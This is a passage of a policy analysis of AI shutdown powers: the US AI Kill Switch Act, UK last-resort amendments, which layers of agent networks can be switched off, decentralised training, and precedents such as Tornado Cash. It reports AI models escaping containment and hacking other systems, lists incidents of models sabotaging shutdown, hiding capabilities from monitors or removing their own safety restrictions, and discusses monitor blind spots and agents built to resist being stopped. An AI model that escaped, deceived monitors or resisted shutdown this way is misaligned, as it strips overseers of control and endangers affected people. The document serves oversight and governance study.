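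Rozenshtein's main criticism is that no standard governed the order. He found its legal framework plausible on its face, but called it a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts. He argues that Congress should set meaningful criteria and a defined process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. Court orders also name particular people, but those people can usually look up the rule and argue that it doesn't apply to them, whereas Anthropic had no published rule to argue from.

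Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for government to have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. So Anthropic and Rozenshtein both wanted Congress to write a law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would supply some of the missing criteria. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into another company's systems.

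The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system or a product that contains one, offers others access through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered system is one whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

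The revenue condition could leave a gap in the law. If "the technology" means a particular model, a new model would be exempt in its first year because it earned nothing the year before. If it means all of a company's large AI systems, established companies would be covered immediately, but a laboratory selling its first product would not, however capable the product. The Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to revise the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, and could use those revisions to close the gap.

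Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and would not need a judge's approval first. The Secretary must determine that one of these incidents has occurred:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
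- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's wording is narrower in that the incident must already have happened, but much broader in that most of the listed incidents require no harm. Under a literal reading of the bill, a shopping agent that kept buying shoes after its principal told it to stop could count as out of control. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate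 to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The bill doesn't count events during "structured testing". This is sensible, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped, and the bill doesn't settle whether such an episode is exempt. A company could argue that all of it was part of a test, and the government could reply that a test ends once the model is attacking somebody else's computers.

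It does allow for partial measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an older version. A partial measure can be better than a full stop. Suppose people's misuse of a model for cyberattacks causes an expected loss of $20 million a day, and shutting the model down would cost its users $50 million a day. A full stop would then cost $30 million a day more than it saved. If blocking only requests about software flaws prevented 90% of the loss and cost users $2 million a day, the net gain would be $16 million a day. A full stop would be the better choice only if the expected loss exceeded $480 million a day, because preventing the remaining 10% would then save more than the extra $48 million it cost users. The order that Anthropic described in June did not include any partial measures.

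Organisations that use agents can also reduce the need for a stop. In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Popovski argues that a shutdown should be the last resort and that an organisation should give each agent only the access its task requires. An agent with a spending limit of $120 can do little financial damage on its own, whatever goes wrong in the model. This is good advice, but it works only if the agent can't change the limit.

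According to Roll Call (2026), Moran said that AI would keep advancing, "and it should". Ted Lieu's office (2026) reported on 6 August that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill this year. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. An opinion article that Lieu's office posted, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), mentions another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk assessments and audits before a model's release. It also mentions laws on AI oversight in California, New York and Illinois. The Trump administration had ordered a separate framework for reviewing models before release. Officials said they had completed it by August but hadn't published the wording.

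### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

British politicians proposed a similar power, but directed it at data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, told the House of Commons in June that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have added a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. Eleven Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members sponsored it.

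Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then took up the idea in the House of Lords. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down a data centre or a widely used AI system. To use that power, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

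Unlike the US bill, this would also cover people who deliberately use AI for an attack, and it requires only a reasonable belief. The harm it describes is more serious, though. A model that merely hid something from its monitors wouldn't qualify. The two proposals also differ in what happens after an order:

| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Clement-Jones amendment (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, and ministers must seek a debate in each House |
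| Challenge | A request to reconsider within 48 hours, which does not pause the order; a federal appeals court if the company files within 60 days | The High Court, at least where ministers use their enforcement powers; it can also order compensation |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day for defying an order | Two years in prison, a fine or both for failing to meet the rules on preparation and restarting |
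| Restart | No rule on when an order ends | Incident report and fixes before operations resume |

A company that only just met the US revenue threshold would owe a full year's covered revenue after disobeying an order for 25 days. It would therefore almost certainly obey before challenging the order, even if it thought the order was mistaken. Since the bill sets no end date for an order, a mistaken one could do a lot of damage before the court ruled. Under the British rule on restarting, a company would at least know what it had to do to reopen.

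Closing a data centre to stop a dangerous model would also take offline the other organisations that rent machines there, and there may be thousands of them. An order against only that AI system would avoid this if its provider could carry it out, but the provider may be in another country.

The government chose a different course. Howse (2026) reported in September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, ministers tabled their own amendment on 19 October to help them understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the amendment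 as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and sanction those that refuse. Smith objected that Parliament would have about one day to examine it.

### The case for state authority

People affected by a state's rules can usually help choose who makes them. The hospital patients whose records two agents might trade can vote, and they can complain to a representative who needs their votes. This accountability to voters, which platforms and protocols lack, is the best answer to the complaint that nobody asked the public about rules for agents.

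A state also has duties to people who never joined the network. A law against trading medical records protects patients even if they haven't signed anything or chosen a filter. It applies to both traders even if both were happy with the deal, and it lets a court award the patients compensation.

States can also compel people to provide information, which shops and protocols cannot do. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could demand documents and testimony from a model provider and inspect its premises after an order. They might learn that a failure began in the model even though every affected shop had blamed its own software. The power to compel information would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a shutdown.

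A state's order to stop can take effect very quickly. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of such an order, whereas Amazon sued Perplexity and waited four months for a preliminary injunction, which it lost on appeal five months later.

However, these advantages don't all come from the same kind of act. The June order was fast but involved little democratic process. Commerce acts for an elected president, but no legislature had approved using export law to switch off an AI model, and the public couldn't read the reasons for the order. An elected government has a stronger claim to obedience when it applies a law that representatives have debated than when it gives an order in an unpublished letter.

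### The case against it

Elections also give a government less authority over people outside its borders. People in India and Brazil lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision by a government they can't vote out. To them, the Commerce Department was much like a platform owner who changes the terms without notice.

British ministers can close a building in London, but a model on servers in Virginia can go on answering requests from British agents. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported the objection that Britain must also rely less on foreign technology. A government can still threaten to shut a foreign company out of its market, but this works best when the market is large, and the company may decide not to come. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld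 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but also describes the October amendment as Britain's first chance to regulate AI, so the British delays must have had other causes, perhaps data protection law or ordinary commercial choices.

Lawmaking is slower than the development of the protocols it would govern. A2A had been public for ten months when NIST announced its initiative. In July 2026, a single MCP release dropped sessions and broke older software. A law specifying how sessions must work would have been out of date the same day. The Kill Switch Act addresses this problem by leaving definitions to an agency that must update them every year. That helps, but it shifts many of the important choices from elected representatives to agency officials.

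A government could make decisions faster by skipping consultation, as Commerce did. But small developers, who have the fewest other ways to be heard, might then lose the chance to point out that a rule would put them out of business.

Large companies may also bend the rules in their own favour. NIST wants industry to lead on standards, and most of the companies that can spare staff for this already hold guaranteed seats at the Agentic AI Foundation. If every agent had to pass a $2 million safety test, a company with 100 million users would pay two cents per user, while a start-up with 10,000 users would pay $200 per user. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but this also leaves dangerous models from smaller companies outside the law.

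Incumbents can also influence individual decisions. Amazon reportedly supplied the evidence behind the June order. It had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and rents computing power to the company, but a direct competitor might have strong reasons to do so. If a private demonstration is enough to take a rival's best model off the market for more than two weeks, companies will have a strong incentive to look for flaws in one another's models and report them to officials instead of to the developer. Publishing the evidence and testing other companies' models for the same flaw would make the process much harder to exploit.

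Finally, officials may use a stop power against companies or speech they dislike. The June order followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of spite, and it may have feared the flaw, but the wider dispute makes the suspicion reasonable. In August a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, although an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

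The danger to lawful speech goes beyond one company, because stopping a model cuts off journalists as well as hackers. The Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention speech. It also requires companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, but the list of incidents is so broad that a hostile official could probably find one. Under the bill, only the company can appeal, not the account holder.

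Both proposals still improve on the June order by naming the official who decides, requiring a report to the legislature and giving a court some part in reviewing the decision. Narrowing the list of incidents, having the order expire on a set date unless a judge extends it, and letting suspended users appeal would remove much of the remaining danger without slowing the first response.

### When there is no company to order

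All of these measures depend on officials being able to identify somebody who runs the system. Commerce could write to Anthropic, and Article 93 applies to a model's provider. The Kill Switch Act applies to large companies that host a model or offer access to it. It probably wouldn't cover a company that only published a model's files for download, or a hobbyist who ran them. CISA has to consider how companies release their models' weights when it updates the definitions, but it can't give the hobbyist's computer a shutdown switch that the Secretary controls. The British amendment would apply to a data centre where the hobbyist rented a machine, but not to a computer at home.

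These laws could therefore stop many agents that buy shoes, because most of them will probably rely on a few large providers. They would do much less to stop two open-weight agents on home computers that trade stolen records and pay on a blockchain. A state could still prosecute the owners if it found them. It could also act against parts of the network the agents use, as the US Treasury did when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hid where payments came from.

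## Which parts of an agent network can be switched off

People who want to shut down an agent network may have any of these targets in mind:

- one agent, such as the program that buys someone's shoes;
- one service that agents use, such as an AI model or a website;
- the whole network of running machines, such as all the computers that keep Ethereum's record;
- the protocol that the machines follow.

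An agent's principal can usually stop it by closing the program. Companies that run many agents want finer control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. The product does this by blocking the credentials the agent needs for its task.

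An operator can turn off its service, but the agents that used it may keep working by moving to another service, as agents built on Fable 5 could after the June order.

Nobody can switch off the whole network alone. Each owner controls one machine or a few, so the network would shut down only if nearly all the owners turned off their machines or something they all depend on failed.

A protocol is a text that anyone can copy. If the Linux Foundation deleted the A2A protocol from its website, agents that already follow it would keep exchanging tasks. A government can punish people for using a protocol, and companies can drop it from their products, but any two people who still have a copy can use it.

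Officials who confuse these targets can demand far too much. Stopping either of two agents is enough to prevent them from trading a stolen list of hospital patients, but halting the blockchain they pay on would interrupt everybody else's payments as well. Officials can also demand too little, because the owner of a stopped agent can start a new copy the next day.

### The systems beneath an agent

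Every agent depends on cables, computers and other systems that somebody operates. These systems differ in who could switch them off, how many people would have to agree to it, and what else would stop working.

Every cable and data centre has an owner based in some country. The owner of a data centre can close it, but this also cuts off every other customer there. An internet provider can disconnect a single home, which stops any agent there that needs the internet but also leaves the household offline. Cutting a long-distance cable achieves much less, because networks reroute data around the break. A government can order all the providers in its territory to disconnect everyone, as several have done during protests. Shops and hospitals then lose internet access too, while machines abroad keep running.

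In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also proposed controlling AI chips, which would work only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. The few companies that make advanced chips, or whoever issued the licences, could then stop a machine anywhere. The countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them, and chips sold without it would be unaffected. Refusing a licence by mistake would also stop anything else the chip was doing, such as medical research.

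Network operators control where data goes. If the company that connects a server to the internet stops carrying its traffic, the server usually becomes unreachable from everywhere. Other networks can block the server's address only for their own customers, and a crude block can cut off hundreds of unrelated websites that share the address. Domain names are easier to remove. The company that runs the .com registry can withdraw a .com name worldwide by itself, which also disables any email addresses under that name. Withdrawing a name works well against a shop or a public directory of agents but does little to a personal agent that only visits other people's websites.

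A cloud company can end one customer's rental without disturbing its other customers. Some agents instead run on machines that many independent owners rent out through a blockchain-based marketplace. An owner can turn off their machine, but the marketplace may assign the work to another one. The work would stop for good only if every owner who might accept it refused, or if whoever can change the marketplace's rules excluded it.

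Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, write that these owners may not know what they are hosting. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. This makes it hard for the owner to refuse one agent and accept another. The owner can still unplug the machine, but that would also stop any other customer's work on it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, also credits these chips with keeping secrets and running programs correctly. It treats constant availability, however, as a strength of blockchains.

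A model provider can close one account or withdraw a model from everyone. It can do either alone, but withdrawing the model stops the work of everyone using it. These powers are of little use if the provider doesn't know when to use them. OpenAI adopted a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reports that staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and that OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

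Such a system depends heavily on its monitor. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each, and its monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every trial and caught only eight attacks every time. These results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer among the company's newest models, so its current monitoring may be better. If the principal runs an open-weight model at home, no provider is monitoring it.

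### Stopping a payment on a blockchain

Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in 2022. Validators put down a deposit in Ethereum's currency and take turns adding blocks to the record. The validator whose turn it is can leave a payment out of the block, but the next validator can put it in. Hu and Rong write that a validator who refused particular transactions would break the rules and face penalties, which is too strong for Ethereum.

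If a new block arrives every t seconds and a fraction s of the validators leave out a certain payment, its average wait is

t/(1 − s).

If the network adds a block every 12 seconds and 90% of validators refuse to include a payment, the payment waits two minutes on average. If 99% refused, it would wait 20 minutes. To keep it out permanently, validators with more than half of the deposits would also have to reject every block that contained it. They could do this without stopping other people's payments, but anyone who relies on the network to treat all payments alike would have reason to leave.

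An Ethereum block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. A minority with just over one-third can therefore prevent this for a time by going offline, and all recent payments would remain provisional.

Some blockchains are harder to stop than others. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other blockchains have had several. They add that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. A smart contract may also contain a pause function, which lets whoever holds the function's key stop the contract alone.

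Payments are often easier to stop where money enters or leaves the blockchain than on the blockchain itself. A bank or a cryptocurrency exchange can freeze an account because it holds the money. Some companies that issue digital dollars can freeze the coins at a given blockchain address. If only the principal holds the key to ordinary Bitcoin, no company can freeze the balance, but a court can order the principal to hand it over, and shops and exchanges can refuse money from the principal's address. Each of these actions can target one agent's money, although a mistaken freeze may leave an innocent person unable to pay the rent.

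### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" to mean how strongly the systems beneath an agent resist intervention or collapse. For any system, they ask who could decisively step in if something had to stop or change. An agent on an ordinary cloud account has low hardness, however sophisticated its AI model is, because the cloud company can close the account. An agent that no single party could stop has high hardness. Hu and Rong call such an agent sovereign, but only in this narrow sense, and they don't claim it has any right to continue.

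Hardness depends on how many people run the machines, who holds the keys, whether anyone can change the code, how the rules change, how the agent pays its costs, and how far past decisions limit later ones. These can vary independently, so Hu and Rong treat hardness as a spectrum. An agent may also be hard to stop in one activity but easy to stop in another.

Truth Terminal, an AI agent created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, posted on X. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a token launched by its supporters was worth $1 billion at its peak. X could have stopped the agent's posts by suspending one account, but that would not have affected the Bitcoin. Another agent, Freysa, decided whether to release the prize money in a game. Nobody could overrule that decision, but the agent had no power over anything else.

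The idea of hardness is useful because it replaces the question of whether AI agents are unstoppable with one that people can investigate. But a single level of hardness can hide the dependencies that matter most. An agent on Ethereum still needs a model to plan with, a machine to run on and, if it buys ordinary goods, someone who will accept or exchange its money.

Suppose four companies sell a model good enough for some agent, 30 would rent it a machine and 100 exchanges would convert its cryptocurrency. An authority that wanted to stop the agent could do so by getting the four model companies to refuse it. More generally, if nᵢ is the number of suppliers that would have to refuse at layer i, the smallest number of refusals that stops the agent is

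k = min(n₁, n₂, …).

Here k is 4, and adding a million validators to the blockchain would not change it. Hu and Rong accept that an agent is vulnerable to failure at any layer, and they suggest that its need for money and computing gives authorities some leverage even where nobody can stop it directly. This applies even to Spore.fun, the platform they give as their example of greatest hardness. Its developers can't end its agents after launch, but the agents still need people to rent machines to them and buy the tokens that pay for the rental.

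The count doesn't measure how hard the agent is to find. An agent that runs an open-weight model at home may depend on a single internet provider, so k is 1, but the police first have to learn which home it is in. For the two agents that trade hospital records, finding them is probably the main obstacle to shutting them down.

Stopping an agent also doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. If a smart contract holds a buyer's $120 until the buyer's agent confirms delivery, and someone shuts the agent down, the seller may never get the money. A refund deadline would keep the money from getting stuck, but someone has to write it into the contract beforehand.

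### If the computing spreads out

The smallest number in such a count is often the number of companies with a good enough model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain how that could change:

1. Stopping a dangerous model today relies on concentrated computing. Training the largest models, or running them for many users, requires specialised chips that mostly sit in large data centres.
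2. This is partly true even of open-weight models, because most people can't afford the machines to run a large one at scale.
3. New methods let computers train a model together while exchanging much less data, so the computers no longer have to be in one building.
4. If thousands of volunteers could train and run a powerful model over the internet without a central coordinator, officials would have no obvious place to intervene.

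Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one company uses several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, so a government can still send that company an order. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and no central body coordinates them, so there would be no company to order. As of July 2025, when they wrote, no project had fully achieved decentralised training, though some startups were aiming for it.

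The hardware still makes this difficult. Training usually requires the computers to exchange updates repeatedly, and one slow machine can hold up all the others. Consider a model with 72 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they take up 144 gigabytes. Sending them once over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take

1,152,000 ÷ 100 = 11,520 seconds,

or 3.2 hours. The fastest links between neighbouring chips in a data centre carry several terabits per second and could do it in under a second. Kryś and colleagues report that the new methods can reduce the need for such exchanges by a factor of as much as 500. In this example, that would bring the average down to about 23 seconds.

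Volunteers have pooled a lot of computing power before. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. But its work was much easier to split into pieces than AI training is, so that number is weak evidence of how large a model volunteers could train.

Decentralised training projects are growing. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on scattered machines. The largest such model that Allen and colleagues knew of in August 2026 was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion. The early decentralised models also did worse on tests than other models of similar size, although their makers were mainly trying to show that the method worked.

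Nobody has established whether decentralised training is affordable. Allen and colleagues complain that its developers seldom report total costs, and that a chip's low advertised hourly price can be misleading. If slow connections leave the chip waiting half the time, each useful hour costs twice the advertised price. The report on Covenant-72B doesn't compare the model's training efficiency with that of training in one data centre.

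Running a trained model is easier than training one. Allen and colleagues say that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would cost $400,000, which a medium-sized company could afford but most households could not. They think scattered computers may suit tasks such as reviewing documents, where the user can wait. An agent could also take all night to look for shoes, but a customer chatting with a shop's assistant would lose patience.

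These limits matter most when someone wants to run many agents or a very large model. A person who wants to run 10,000 capable agents needs a lot of chips and electricity, which a cloud company or power supplier can cut off. Someone who wants one agent may manage with a smaller open-weight model on a single computer. Cheaper chips would help both, but so far officials have much more control over large operations than over a single agent because computing is concentrated.

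Kryś and colleagues expect the largest technology companies to keep their lead, since they can adopt any technique that helps volunteers and have far more chips. If so, the most capable models could usually still be switched off by order. Volunteer training would have a greater effect if companies stopped releasing open-weight models, because volunteers could still produce models that anyone could copy. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in volunteer training, which could prevent a few companies from controlling AI and let people train models on private data without handing the data over.

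### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Two closely connected projects that drew wide attention in early 2026 differed greatly in how easily they could be stopped. One, OpenClaw, is free agent software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. He settled on its current name on 30 January 2026, after several others including Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and passes them to an AI model, which may run on a provider's servers or on the user's hardware.

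Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. The site soon claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) analysed posts and comments collected from 175,036 agents over 61 days and found that 62.8% of the posts were commands to create cryptocurrency tokens.

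Large companies soon became involved in both projects. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, and wrote on his personal site, steipete, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay independent. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March and hired its two founders, according to *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (Sriram, 2026).

A shutdown had already shown that one operator could stop all of Moltbook. Wiz found a flaw that exposed private messages and more than a million credentials. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours from 31 January or 1 February (Li gives both dates) and came back on 3 February. Every agent's login had stopped working, so owners had to reconnect each agent by hand.

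To see which agents returned, Li measured how regularly each one posted. OpenClaw agents woke on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li took steady posting as a sign that an agent was working by itself and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting it. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Agents scoring below 0.5 were classed as autonomous, and those above 1 as influenced by a person. Agents with irregular patterns came back first, and about three-quarters of the originally autonomous ones did not reappear during the study. The autonomous agents could not restore their own logins, though some of their owners may also have lost interest, since the excitement was already fading.

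The shutdown stopped the agents' activity on Moltbook but left OpenClaw running on their owners' computers. Moltbook's operator had some influence over the agents on those computers. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), they regularly downloaded a file of instructions from the site and followed it as a checklist. On 5 February the operator shortened the interval from four hours to 30 minutes. Three days later it limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their actions fell by 88%. Falling interest may explain part of the drop, since the figure only compares activity before and after the limit. An owner could end the operator's influence by disconnecting the agent from Moltbook.

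OpenClaw's dependence on model providers became clear in April. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reported that from 4 April Anthropic stopped customers from using ordinary Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, because such tools put "an outsized strain" on its systems. Customers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid separately. The Next Web (2026) reported that costs for thousands of users could rise by up to 50 times. In May Anthropic again allowed some use under its subscriptions, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Some customers said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex.

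Anthropic could therefore make OpenClaw much more expensive to use with Claude, and could have cut it off from Claude altogether. It could not remove OpenClaw from anyone's computer or stop users from choosing another model. Users who want to avoid providers can install a version from Nvidia that comes with open models and runs on their own hardware, though they have to buy it.

| Part | Who could end it | What would continue |
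|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Meta | OpenClaw agents on their owners' computers |
| OpenClaw's access to Claude | Anthropic | OpenClaw with other models |
| Official downloads and updates | The OpenClaw Foundation | Installed copies, and versions that other people publish |
| One installed copy | The computer's owner | All the other copies |
| Every installed copy | Only all the owners together | The published code |

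The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, said in mid-2026 that, by its own count, people were creating 4.5 million new installations a week. The figure doesn't show how many remained in use. The foundation releases the code under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. If the foundation closed, other programmers could continue the work, but users would have to decide whose updates to trust.

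The foundation's independence has limits too. OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger, who works there, still makes the main technical decisions. OpenAI could withdraw its money and reassign its staff, which would probably slow development. OpenAI has promised to keep the project open and independent. If it broke that promise, it still couldn't recall the existing copies.

A government has more ways to act against OpenClaw on computers it controls. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities restricted its use at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing security risks. An employer can enforce such a rule by inspecting its office machines. At the same time, several local governments were announcing support for businesses that build on OpenClaw.

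## What happened when authorities tried to stop decentralised networks

Courts and governments have tried to stop several networks that had no single operator, with very different results.

### Napster and BitTorrent

Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999, was only partly decentralised. Songs passed directly between users' computers, but Napster's servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued within months. A federal appeals court ruled largely in their favour in February 2001, and Napster switched off the service that July. Users still had their songs and the software, but they couldn't find each other's songs without the index, so use of Napster's network ended.

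In the same month, the programmer Bram Cohen released BitTorrent, a protocol that splits a file into small pieces. Each downloader fetches pieces from many other people and passes on the ones they already have. At first, their computers needed a server called a tracker to find each other, but from 2005 they could also do this without one. The protocol has many lawful uses, such as distributing free operating systems.

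BitTorrent had no central index to close, so film and music companies pursued websites that listed pirated files. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known one, the Pirate Bay, in May 2006, but the site was back within days. A Swedish court convicted four people connected with it in 2009, and courts in several countries ordered internet providers to block the site. People kept using BitTorrent, and in 2018 the network equipment company Sandvine estimated that it made up about 22% of data uploaded worldwide. Its share of traffic has fallen a lot since the 2000s, probably more because of cheap legal streaming than because of the court cases.

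Meta could shut down Moltbook much as Napster shut down its index, whereas OpenClaw is closer to BitTorrent.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin's miners compete to add blocks by performing huge numbers of calculations. In April 2021 about 46% of their computing power was in China, according to a Cambridge University index. The Chinese government announced a crackdown in May, several provinces closed mines in June, and the central authorities banned mining nationwide in September.

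Bitcoin's total computing power fell by roughly half between May and early July, so new blocks arrived more slowly. The protocol corrects for this automatically. It aims for one block every ten minutes, and after every 2,016 blocks it resets the difficulty of the calculations. If those blocks took T minutes instead of the intended 20,160, then

new difficulty = old difficulty × 20,160/T.

On 3 July Bitcoin's mining difficulty fell by 28%, the largest cut in its history. The previous 2,016 blocks must therefore have taken 20,160/0.72 = 28,000 minutes, or 13.9 minutes per block. In the weeks when the ban hit hardest, each block took on average about four minutes longer than usual. Payments continued, and nobody lost any Bitcoin because of the slowdown.

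Many miners shipped their machines abroad. The United States' share of the computing power rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, and the worldwide total had recovered by about the end of the year. According to the index, China's share dropped to zero in July and August but was back at 22% in September. A whole industry is unlikely to have closed and reopened that quickly, so many miners in China had probably carried on in secret by disguising the internet addresses the index relied on.

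China's ban on Bitcoin mining drove a lot of it out of the country but barely affected people who used Bitcoin. No single country could do more than this while others were willing to take the machines. Miners who moved also became subject to new governments. Kazakhstan had taken in many of them, and when it shut down its internet during protests in January 2022, the mines there lost their connection too.

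### How Tornado Cash works

Payments on Ethereum are public. A landlord who receives rent from a tenant's Ethereum address can look up every other payment to and from it. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts launched in 2019, hides the connection between the address that pays money in and the one that takes it out. It works as follows:

1. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH, in a pool with other people's deposits of the same size. The deposit includes a code computed from a secret number.
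2. The user waits while other people make deposits.
3. The user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which, and gives a new address.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to that address.

If a pool contains N deposits that an outsider can't tell apart, the outsider has a 1 in N chance of guessing which one a withdrawal came from. Each user's privacy therefore depends on how many other people use the pool.

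In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools' contracts. After that, nobody could alter or stop the contracts without changing Ethereum itself (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, 2024).

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a program that held money without an operator, on its sanctions list and prohibited Americans from dealing with it. Earlier sanctions had targeted countries, organisations and people, but never a program of this kind. The Treasury alleged that criminals, including the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash. Lazarus had stolen more than $600 million from Ronin, a blockchain project.

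### How much use remained

The contracts kept working, but most of their users left. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) counts deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly activity before the sanctions | More than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals | Often more than 4,000 transactions | About 500 transactions at its peak |
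| First-time depositors per week before | More than 600 | Up to 860 | Up to about 120 |
| First-time withdrawers per week before | More than 900 | Up to 1,500 | Up to about 260 |
| Weekly activity in later years | Low hundreds | Low hundreds | Double digits |

Activity and the number of new users both fell by more than 90% on all three within about a month. Neither recovered in the three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, which is as far as the data go. The abstract mentions a partial recovery, but none of the study's weekly figures shows one.

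The fall on Ethereum was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Cristodaro and colleagues count 201,751 deposits there over the whole period. At 3,800 a week, they would have taken only 53 weeks, but the service had been running for more than two and a half years before the sanctions. The 3,800 must therefore be the rate during a busy stretch, not the average. Brownworth and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, found averages that fit the total much better: 1,184 deposits a week before the sanctions and 307 afterwards, a fall of 74%.

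The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ETH and lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more after the sanctions than before. The Zurich totals make it possible to check. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool and multiplying by the size of a deposit gives

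0.1 × 4,139 + 1 × 2,944 + 10 × 1,531 + 100 × 1,294 ≈ 148,000 ETH

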